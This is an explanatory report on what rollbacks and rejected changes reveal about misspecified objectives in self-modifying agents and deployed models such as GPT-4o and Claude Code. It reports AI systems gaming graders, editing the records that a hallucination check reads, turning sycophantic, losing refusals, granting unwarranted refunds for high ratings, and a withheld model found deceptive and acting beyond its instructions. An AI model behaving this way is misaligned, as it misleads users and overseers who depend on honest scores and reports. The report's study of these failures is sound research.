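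A history with few reversals may reflect a good objective, poor detection, or too little time for reversals to occur. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of the Linux operating system, found that the median delay before developers reverted a patch was 20 days for one type of patch and 250 days for another.

Suppose a wrong objective has let ten harmful changes into use. If people have a 50% chance of noticing and reversing each one, the chance that they reverse none is about 0.1%. If they have only a 5% chance, it is about 60%. Assume for simplicity that a good objective never leads to a conflicting reversal. A reader who starts with a 10% probability that the objective is wrong, and finds no conflicting reversals, should then lower that probability to about 0.01% if the chance of noticing and reversing each change is 50%, but only to about 6% if it is 5%.

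## What patterns appear in the histories of self-modifying agents?

In published experiments with self-modifying agents, hardly any changes were reversed because of outside evidence and then retested, because most experiments end before anyone depends on the agent. Their histories consist mainly of changes that were kept or rejected, though some researchers also ran tests that the gate never used. The studies are small and mostly use standard benchmarks. None of the studies below tested whether a rollback history can predict that an objective is misspecified. Their histories contain several patterns that a reader might take for signs of a wrong objective, but some of these have a simpler explanation.

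### Repairs that break something else

An agent that writes itself a new rule after a failure may fix that failure and cause others. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of how often this happened. The agent in the study keeps written rules for itself, while its model's weights stay fixed. A monitor scores each of the agent's turns from 0 to 1. It posts a notice if a score goes ten turns without improving and has never reached 0.5, or if a score drops more than 0.15 below its earlier best. The agent can then read the notice, look at what went wrong and propose a rule.

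The gate is outside the agent's control. It applies the new rule and reruns up to three past sessions that had the same kind of failure, plus up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some scores were good. The gate keeps the rule if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session and lowers no score in any session by 0.05 or more. If a task is impractical to rerun, the gate checks whether the failure recurs in the next three sessions but doesn't check for damage elsewhere.

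The researchers compared the agent with and without this system in 16 pairs of runs, one for each combination of four language models and four task sets. The tasks covered everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. Both runs in a pair used the same tasks in the same order. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244.

Based on reruns, the gate kept 420 of 803 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not improved the failure that prompted them. The other 211 (55%) had improved it but had made a protected score worse. In total, 631 rules improved the failure that prompted them, and a third of those made a protected score worse.

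A gate that tested each rule only against the failure that prompted it would have kept all 211 rules. But the damage appeared in scores the system already used, so the overall objective captured the harm. The target of each repair was too narrow, which engineers can address by testing each rule on more sessions.

Chance could explain part of the 211. The gate compares each rerun with the session's original score, not with a fresh run under the old rules. It picks failed sessions because a score was low and protected cases because scores were high, and unusual scores tend to move back towards the average on a second attempt. A rule that did nothing could therefore seem to fix the failure and break the protected case. The gate also makes many comparisons. Five sessions with four scores each give 20, and if each had a 2% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject about a third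 of harmless rules:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The true share could be higher or lower than the one observed. Some of the falls were large, including one of 0.60 in task completion, but Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary between identical reruns, so some falls may be due to chance. The gate probably also missed some real damage, because it had only two protected cases.

The agent scored higher with the system than without it in all 16 pairs, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. This doesn't show that the gate helped, because there was no run in which the agent kept its rules without a gate.

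### Accepted changes that do harm together

Changes that each pass the gate may still do harm as they accumulate. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the app tasks, the agent went from 0.017 ahead of its unmodified twin in the first quarter of the run to 0.016 behind it in the last. Meanwhile, the number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the model to use well.

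Five runs had this kind of data, and the lead grew in three of them. The decline is suggestive at most, because a trend that strong would appear by chance in about one run in 50, which gives about a 10% chance of seeing at least one in five runs.

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. In its system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 edits the harness of an agent that may run on a different model. In each round, Claude studies records of the agent's work, proposes edits and lists the tasks it expects each edit to fix. The system's gate rejects an edit if the agent then fails any task it had already solved. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of two attempts.

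In one set of tasks, an agent handled simulated support conversations for a telecoms company and was scored on whether it followed company policy. In every round from 2 to 6, the system added another reminder to the agent's prompt or control code. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The reviewing stage flagged that all five accepted edits were of the same kind, but approved a sixth because the earlier edits had mostly fixed the tasks they were expected to fix. Compliance then fell by 14 points, to 80.7%. It recovered to 99.1% by round 9, after the system had replaced the reminders with a structural change.

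The two-attempt rule helps explain why no check on a single edit caught the problem. If the agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, it will solve the task within two attempts 99% of the time. If conflicting reminders cut its success rate to 70%, it will still do so 91% of the time, so the gate will usually show no change. Even at 50%, it will solve the task three times out of four. The record of forecasts also missed the problem, because it counted only the tasks that an edit was supposed to fix, not damage to others.

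The 14-point fall is unlikely to have been chance, since it disappeared once the reminders were gone. But the benchmark score recorded the fall, so the history suggests that the tests were too insensitive and gives no reason to doubt the objective. Someone watching the score might also have taken the five-point drop before the sixth reminder as a warning.

### Forecasts that stop coming true

When a system forecasts the effect of each edit, readers can check those forecasts as well as the score. The HarnessX team ran an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In round 3, the system fixed 80% of the tasks it expected to fix. By round 7, that share had fallen to zero. Nearly all the edits in rounds 4 to 7 were small changes to the prompt, and each round gained less than one point. The only structural edit in that period fixed one of the seven tasks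 it was meant to fix.

The researchers call this under-exploration, meaning the agent kept making prompt edits after they had stopped helping. The agent may also have been running out of failures to fix. Its score peaked at 94.8% in round 7, which left only seven of the 134 tasks unsolved. Those were probably the hardest, and with so few tasks the hit rate can drop to zero without much having changed. Neither explanation implies the objective is wrong, since an agent can run out of good ideas or fixable failures while pursuing the right goal.

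### A gain that came partly from the grader

The HarnessX case that does concern the objective comes from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The grader accepts only answers that exactly match the reference. By round 10, the system had found that the agent got empty pages whenever it tried to open Wikipedia. It wrote a tool that fetches articles through Wikipedia's API, told the agent to try it first, and undid some changes that had lowered the score in round 9. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, a gain of five of the 103 questions, and five of the seven tasks that the edit was expected to help now passed.

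Everything the gate could check looked good. In the next round, the records of the agent's work showed that the tool had fixed retrieval for most of the newly passed questions, but that the agent had passed others by exploiting regularities in the expected answer format, without retrieving the information. In round 12, the system limited the tool to questions whose answers it could cross-check by a second route.

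This is evidence of a misspecified objective, because the grader gave full marks for answers that the agent had not properly found. The researchers don't say how many questions were affected, so the size of the problem is unclear. Much of the five-question gain may be unrelated to the new tool or the grader. The score was 77.7% before the faulty changes in round 9, so undoing them could account for three of the five questions. The team's settings also treat changes of up to 5% in a single round as noise. But the evidence about the grader doesn't depend on the size of the gain, because it comes from how the agent reached its answers.

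A falling score can show that an agent has lost earlier abilities, although *HarnessX* claims that scores alone could not have revealed this, reward hacking or under-exploration. In another GAIA run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the score fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% by the end, even though the gate was supposed to reject any edit that broke a solved task. The paper uses this 24.3-point drop, which far exceeds its margin of error of 8.5 points, to confirm that the agent had lost abilities, though the score doesn't explain why.

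Under-exploration is partly visible in the score, which stops rising. But the score also stops rising when no failures are left to fix, so a reader needs the list of edits to tell whether the agent was only trying similar changes. An exploited grader isn't visible in the score at all, because a correct answer adds the same amount whether or not the agent looked it up.

### A record score with no outside gain

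Sometimes a second score reveals the problem. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a system at Amazon that retrained one of Nvidia's Nemotron language models to solve logic puzzles for a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight coding agents tried different changes to the training data and settings. Another agent summarised the results, and a supervising agent rewrote the search policy, the set of instructions for the next round. The policy includes a growing list of failed ideas under the heading "Don't waste budget on", so past failures directly shape later changes. The Nemotron model is separate from the agents that train it, but the system updates itself when it rewrites its own search policy.

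The agents could see an internal score on puzzles of their own and the model's score on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | What the agents tried | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score, mainly on equation puzzles | 0.93 | 0.85 |
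| 4 | Rebalancing the puzzle types to help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal score and the leaderboard score rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents found ways to raise the score on equation puzzles, which had been stuck at about 0.65, to as much as 0.82. The internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score didn't get worse. For round 4, the supervising agent therefore asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

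A history with only the internal score would show round 3 as the best of the campaign and round 4 as a setback. The scores may differ because the internal score gives equation puzzles more weight than the competition does, in which case the internal score is misspecified. Or the model may have learned quirks of the puzzles in the internal set without getting better at equations, in which case the test was too narrow. Retesting the saved models on new puzzles from the same source would help distinguish between these explanations.

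The system's builders deserve some of the credit for the change of policy, which Shi and colleagues present as the system's own discovery that its measure had become misleading. The builders had given the supervising agent instructions it couldn't edit, telling it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the scores as a signal. Without those instructions, the agents might have kept raising the internal score.

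The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The final leaderboard score of 0.86 put the model eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the leader's 0.87. But the rise from 0.85 to 0.86 is small enough to be luck, so it is weak evidence that the new policy worked. The leaderboard also stopped being an outside measure once the system used it to decide what to try next, because it was then part of the gate.

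### Changes to how success is recorded

An agent that can edit its own code may be able to change the records used to calculate its score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites itself and then takes a programming test. The system saves every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Any saved version can become the parent of a new one, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original.

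Two of that version's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both, so a low-scoring entry in a history isn't necessarily a mistake. The drops may also be partly noise, since most versions were tested on at most 60 tasks, which gives a typical error of about six points.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to reduce hallucinations about tools, in which a model describes using a tool it never ran. An automatic check searched the agent's records for signs of these hallucinations. At least one version improved its score by changing those records, so that the check stopped finding hallucinations whether or not they still occurred.

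The score in that experiment rewarded a lack of detected hallucinations, while the researchers wanted a lack of hallucinations, so the objective was clearly misspecified. An edit that only tidied the logs could have the same effect by accident, so the score alone is little evidence of why the agent made the change. The score would be equally wrong either way. The change Karpathy's agent made to the random seed is a different case, because the scoring there still worked properly.

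The archive is useful here because it links every version to its parent and stores the code and test results. A reader can find the edit at which the score jumped, compare the code before and after, and see that the edit affected the records used for scoring. If the log contained only scores, the reader would see a large improvement but not its cause.

Faulty records can also make an agent look worse than it is. While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the language models judging the agent's work were marking it down for using the system's read-only tools, such as the one for reading notices. The judges criticized these harmless actions in 14% of a sample of their written explanations, and there were 31 false scores of zero. After the researchers told the judges to treat such actions as neutral, the share fell to 0.17% and only one false zero remained. A gate that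 relied on the original judges could have rejected good rules.

### Failures that the score hides

A score may include what the designers care about but give it too little weight. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. Only 3% of the patients had brain fog from long COVID, so a prompt that always answered "no" would have been 97% accurate for that symptom. One version of the system's prompt was 95% accurate but detected no cases.

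The share of true cases that the system found swung between all and none from one version to the next, and the swings were worst for the rarest symptom. The small number of cases could explain much of this. If a validation set has 100 patients and 3% have the symptom, there are only three cases to find, and a slight change in wording might make the system find or miss all of them. The swings therefore suggest that the tests included too few cases, while the 95% figure suggests a flaw in the measure itself.

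When the hospital's researchers added a second agent to correct the system as it ran, the swings got worse. Letting the system finish and then choosing the best version from its whole history worked better. On brain fog, the chosen version beat an expert-written list of search terms by 331%. This approach requires keeping every version and choosing among them with a better measure than accuracy.

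### Losses in something that nobody scored

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for damage that the score did not measure at all. They tested the safety of systems before and after the systems improved themselves at ordinary tasks such as coding. They call such harmful drift "misevolution". Two of their experiments used the same set of requests for harmful code.

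| What the system changed | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: coding strategies saved over three rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of changes to improve coding scores | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The agents used different language models in the two experiments, which may be why their starting points are so far apart.

In the memory experiment, the researchers compared an agent that had no saved strategies with one that had them in its prompt. A long prompt of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse, whoever wrote the advice, so the result doesn't show that self-improvement in particular is to blame. But the memory does seem to matter, because the refusal rate recovered to 66.9% when the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself.

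The workflow experiment has a simple possible explanation. The system ended up with a workflow that makes three attempts at each request and combines them into one answer. Suppose that each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, that the attempts are independent, and that the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. It would then refuse

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. The attempts probably weren't independent, because the researchers used settings that leave little to chance, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows how "make three attempts and use the best" could look like a harmless improvement in a log and still remove most of an agent's refusals.

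The researchers also tested several models that had retrained on data they generated themselves, and all of them had become less safe. When they repeated the training for two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These losses suggest a wrong objective if the designers wanted the agent to keep refusing harmful requests, as they presumably did. The histories would still show a series of accepted improvements with no reversals, because the coding score didn't measure refusals and the agents had no users to complain.

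In another experiment, Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 interactions. The agent stored its past actions and their customer ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten new requests after every ten interactions. It behaved well at first, then suddenly became much worse after interaction 60. According to the logs, the agent had agreed to an unreasonable refund between interactions 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

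With only ten requests per test, the exact timing is uncertain. The researchers also ran a more controlled version, with 40 scenarios and memories they wrote themselves. Agents running on leading models followed what had worked in the past, against the interests of the customer or the company, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, they never did. The researchers designed the memories to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

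Ratings are a misspecified objective for a company that wants satisfied customers but doesn't want to refund everyone who asks. An unreasonable refund would appear in the agent's history as another highly rated memory, so an engineer who saw only the ratings would have no reason to remove it.

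## What have rollbacks of deployed models shown about their objectives?

Companies made the updates to ChatGPT and Claude that they later had to undo, so none of these was a self-update. The cases are still useful because users depended on these models. A company that updates a deployed model has measures it wants to raise, and it may first try the new version on a small share of its users. If it withdraws the update after public complaints, it usually has to explain why.

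### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and retrained it several times over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these updates worked. Engineers separately tested many small adjustments to the training, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. The training ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives ratings from a set of reward signals, and becomes more likely to produce highly rated responses. The signals included correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and their relative weights shaped what the model learned.

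OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them when it should not. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as exploiting the quirks of its human evaluators to look better without improving its responses, which is what a misspecified objective would encourage.

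A small example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a share w of the total weight, the rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer wins once w is more than a third. If three changes each shift the balance by the equivalent of 0.15 in w, the candid answer still wins with any one or two of them, but the flattering answer wins with all three. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would therefore have found nothing wrong.

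OpenAI did also test the combined model, and had four kinds of evidence about it by the end of its first weekend in use:

| Evidence | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Before launch | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users, using ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Before launch | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations between the model and expert testers | Before launch | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
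| User feedback and internal signals after full release | 25–27 April | The behaviour did not meet OpenAI's expectations |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable metrics against the unease of a few testers, and it chose to launch.

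The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

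In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's explanation to a good outage postmortem. He thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. OpenAI largely agrees, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. The testers were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

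### How much of OpenAI's diagnosis can we rely on?

OpenAI calls its account of what caused the sycophancy an "early assessment", and says only that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Retraining the model without the new reward signal would have tested the diagnosis, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once.

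OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That may be true, but people noticed the problem within a weekend.

The evidence against the launch procedure is stronger than the evidence against any one reward signal. Whichever change made the model sycophantic, the model passed OpenAI's tests and trial release despite violating a standard the company had already written down. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so it partly measured how well the model had learned to get good ratings. A person whose anger the model had just encouraged might well press thumbs-up, and the harmful response would then be counted as a success. A larger trial would have produced more of these errors.

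This is the closest of the cases here to a conflicting reversal. The A/B test used new conversations with live users, so it partly served as a retest, and the users' approval seems to have been real. But OpenAI gives no figures for the gain and doesn't report repeating the comparison after the complaints.

User ratings helped to get the update approved, and user complaints later helped to get it rolled back. "What users want" is therefore a poor description of the intended objective unless it specifies which users and what they were asked.

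### Complaints with an ordinary cause

Users of Anthropic's Claude models also began to complain about the quality of responses in August 2025, and the company's tests again failed to show a problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the postmortem, which found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% of them in the worst hour, on 31 August.
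- Misconfigured servers corrupted some of the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- An old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, engineers rolled back the faulty server configuration on 2 September and the change behind the compiler problem on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3. They fixed the routing logic rather than rolling it back. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. The report dates one fault in Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, so some users had worse answers for a month.

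In a bare log, this episode would look much like the GPT-4o update, with good test results, user complaints and then a rollback. But a higher score had not led Anthropic to adopt the faults, and the company could restore the quality of the answers without changing its aims, because corrupted answers are bad by almost any measure, including the ones it was already using.

Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to detect the bugs in Claude because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). For example, if a bug disturbs 5% of requests and Claude still reaches the right answer in four-fifths of them, the score falls by only one point. In a test of a few hundred tasks, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users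 had not reported, so they had trouble finding examples of the failures.

A larger or better test of the same kind would have found the faults in Claude, but would probably have confirmed that users liked the new GPT-4o.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic reverted or fixed three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. These changes resemble an agent's self-updates more than the GPT-4o case does, because they altered settings, code and a prompt but not the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives enough detail to consider them separately, and each has a different explanation.

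On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code's model does before it answers, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic accepted the loss. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April the company restored the old default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

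The tests had detected the loss in this case, but Anthropic had given that result too little weight. This is evidence of a misspecified objective, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had added notices telling people how to raise the setting, and most of them kept the lower default. A gate that counted users' choices would have treated this as approval. People often keep a default whether or not it suits them, but the complaints may also have come mainly from people with unusually hard tasks. The reversal shows that enough customers wanted more reasoning to change Anthropic's mind, but not what most of them would have chosen.

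The problem with the 26 March change was simply a bug. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that it would be faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program went on clearing the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had done things, and became repetitive.

The bug also worked against the purpose of the change. Anthropic believes it repeatedly made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which used up customers' allowances faster. When a change fails by the standard that justified it, the failure gives little reason to suspect that standard. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also helped hide it. Engineers needed more than a week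 to find the cause, and they fixed the change on 10 April rather than rolling it back.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%, and they removed it on 20 April.

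A 3% fall on one test out of many could be chance, but that is less likely because performance fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The original tests and the broader ones were both meant to measure how well the agent does its work, so the most likely fault is that the original set was too narrow. Anthropic now requires a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt. The episode could also be seen as a conflict between brevity and quality, but Anthropic doesn't report whether users benefited from the shorter responses.

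The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. If it had just restored the early March version, all three problems would have ended, but its rollback history would have contained one reversal with no clear cause.

### A reward for goblins

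OpenAI has published better evidence about a reward signal in a much less serious case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI discovered the increase partly by chance. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

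The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it came from. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained about

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as any other response.

OpenAI then examined the reward signal used to train the Nerdy personality. It compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the signal scored responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

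This evidence is more direct than anything in the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI examined the reward's scores instead of inferring a fault from users' reactions. It doesn't quite show that the reward favoured the word itself. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. Engineers could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the response. In either case, the reward encouraged a habit that OpenAI did not want.

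OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then on data that included model-written references to goblins, so it still had the habit of mentioning them.

A rollback history would have helped little here, because no test score fell, no single release was clearly at fault, and one mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless. OpenAI found the cause by counting words across several generations of models and then inspecting the reward.

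### A model that OpenAI stopped before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests, CNA reported in late September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

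Tests in OpenAI's gate stopped this model before it went into use, so it was a rejection and left no complaints or trial results. Still, it is the same kind of evidence as a reversal, because a model that its developers expected to be more capable did worse on something else they cared about. OpenAI had made progress on this before. Its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* described the previous model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the scope of its authority.

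The two results may be connected. If training rewards an agent for finishing long tasks unaided, then stopping to ask a person for directions or admitting failure may reduce its reward. That would be a familiar kind of misspecified objective. But this is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published the scores or said what in the training caused the behaviour. A fault in the training data, for example, could have had a similar effect.

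The GPT-4o rollback may have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. After the rollback, it promised to treat deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. A company can therefore use one rollback to improve how it decides whether to launch later models. But once it uses its deception tests to make that decision, they are no longer an independent measure.

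In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A related problem for anyone who wants to learn from the case is that only OpenAI can check the explanation.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What approved it | What condemned it | Time to reversal or repair | Stated cause | What this establishes |
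|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Offline tests and A/B test | User feedback and internal signals | 4 days from the start of the rollout to the start of the rollback | Several changes, including a reward from user ratings | The launch measures missed sycophancy; the role of each training change is uncertain |
| Claude infrastructure bugs, 2025 | No quality gain claimed; tests missed the faults | User reports | About 8 to 30 days for the main faults | Routing, configuration and compiler faults | Weak detection; nothing against the objective |
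| Claude Code: less reasoning, 2026 | Shorter waits for a small loss of intelligence | User complaints | 34 days | Wrong tradeoff | Probably too little weight on intelligence |
| Claude Code: clearing old reasoning, 2026 | Code reviews and automated tests | User complaints | 15 days | A bug | A defect |
| Claude Code: word limits, 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests | A broader set of tests | 4 days | The instruction, combined with other prompt changes | The original tests were too narrow |
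| Goblin habit, 2025–26 | A reward for a playful style | Users, staff and word counts | About 4 months | The reward favoured responses with creature words | The reward encouraged an unwanted habit |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Expected gains in unaided work | Internal alignment tests | Never released | None published | Expected capability and alignment diverged; the reason is unknown |

The speed of a reversal is weak evidence of whether the objective was misspecified. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic removed the word limits just as fast, but only the GPT-4o reversal gives much reason to doubt that the company was measuring the right things. The stated cause of a reversal is more informative if the company has tested it. Anthropic tested its explanation by removing the word-limit instruction and measuring the difference, and OpenAI did something similar when it compared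 the rewards for responses with and without goblins.

These cases are a selected sample, because updates that a company reverses quietly, or that do harm nobody notices, don't lead to a public explanation. A fall in refusals of harmful requests, like the one that Shao and colleagues measured, might never lead to one. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, and that it did so this time because of the scale and complexity of the problems. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information.

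The companies also write these explanations themselves, and an infrastructure bug is less embarrassing to admit than a badly chosen goal. Nothing suggests that any of the accounts is false, but outsiders can't repeat the tests behind them. No one can use the published cases to estimate how often conflicting reversals ordinarily happen, because the companies haven't published the reversals that attracted no attention.

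## When does undoing a change fail to undo its effects?

A rollback alone does not undo what the withdrawn version has already written, sent or broken. For example, OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, but it could not take back advice that people had already acted on. These lasting effects also make a rollback history harder to interpret, because an outside measure may stay bad after engineers undo the change that worsened it.

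### Data and programs that no longer match

Suppose a new release of a shop's program splits each customer's address from one line of text into separate fields for street, town and postcode. The release has a serious bug, so engineers restore the old program, which can't read the separate fields. They could also restore yesterday's copy of the database, but they would lose every order customers have placed since.

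Hilton recommends an extra release so that engineers can roll back software after a change in data format. If version v is in use, they first release v+1, which does exactly what v does but can also handle the new format. They convert the data, then release v+2, which uses the new format. If v+2 fails, they can return to v+1 without touching the data. Somebody still has to notice in advance that a change affects stored data, which may be harder when an agent writes the changes.

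Programs also depend on one another. If the shop's program starts to use a new feature of a payments service, the payments team can break the shop's program by rolling back the release that added it. Hilton suggests assuming that any service might go back one version, so the shop should wait for one more release of the payments service before relying on the feature.

### Computers that could not receive the repair

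On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update affected 8.5 million devices, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (2024).

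The update contained patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. One pattern checked a 21st piece of data, but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier updates had accepted any value in the 21st place and so had never exposed the fault. CrowdStrike says in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that it has since begun to release such updates in stages.

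Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. A crashed computer had to start up and stay running long enough to download the corrected file, but Falcon loads early in start-up, so the computer could crash again first. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* advised customers to reboot, preferably on a wired connection so that the download would begin sooner. If the computer crashed again, customers had to start it in safe mode and make the repair by hand in CrowdStrike's driver folder. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connecting to Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level, which is within the normal weekly variation. The repairs went on for days, although a release log would record a change that lasted 78 minutes.

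### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can also stay down when nothing in it is still broken. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the trigger is gone.

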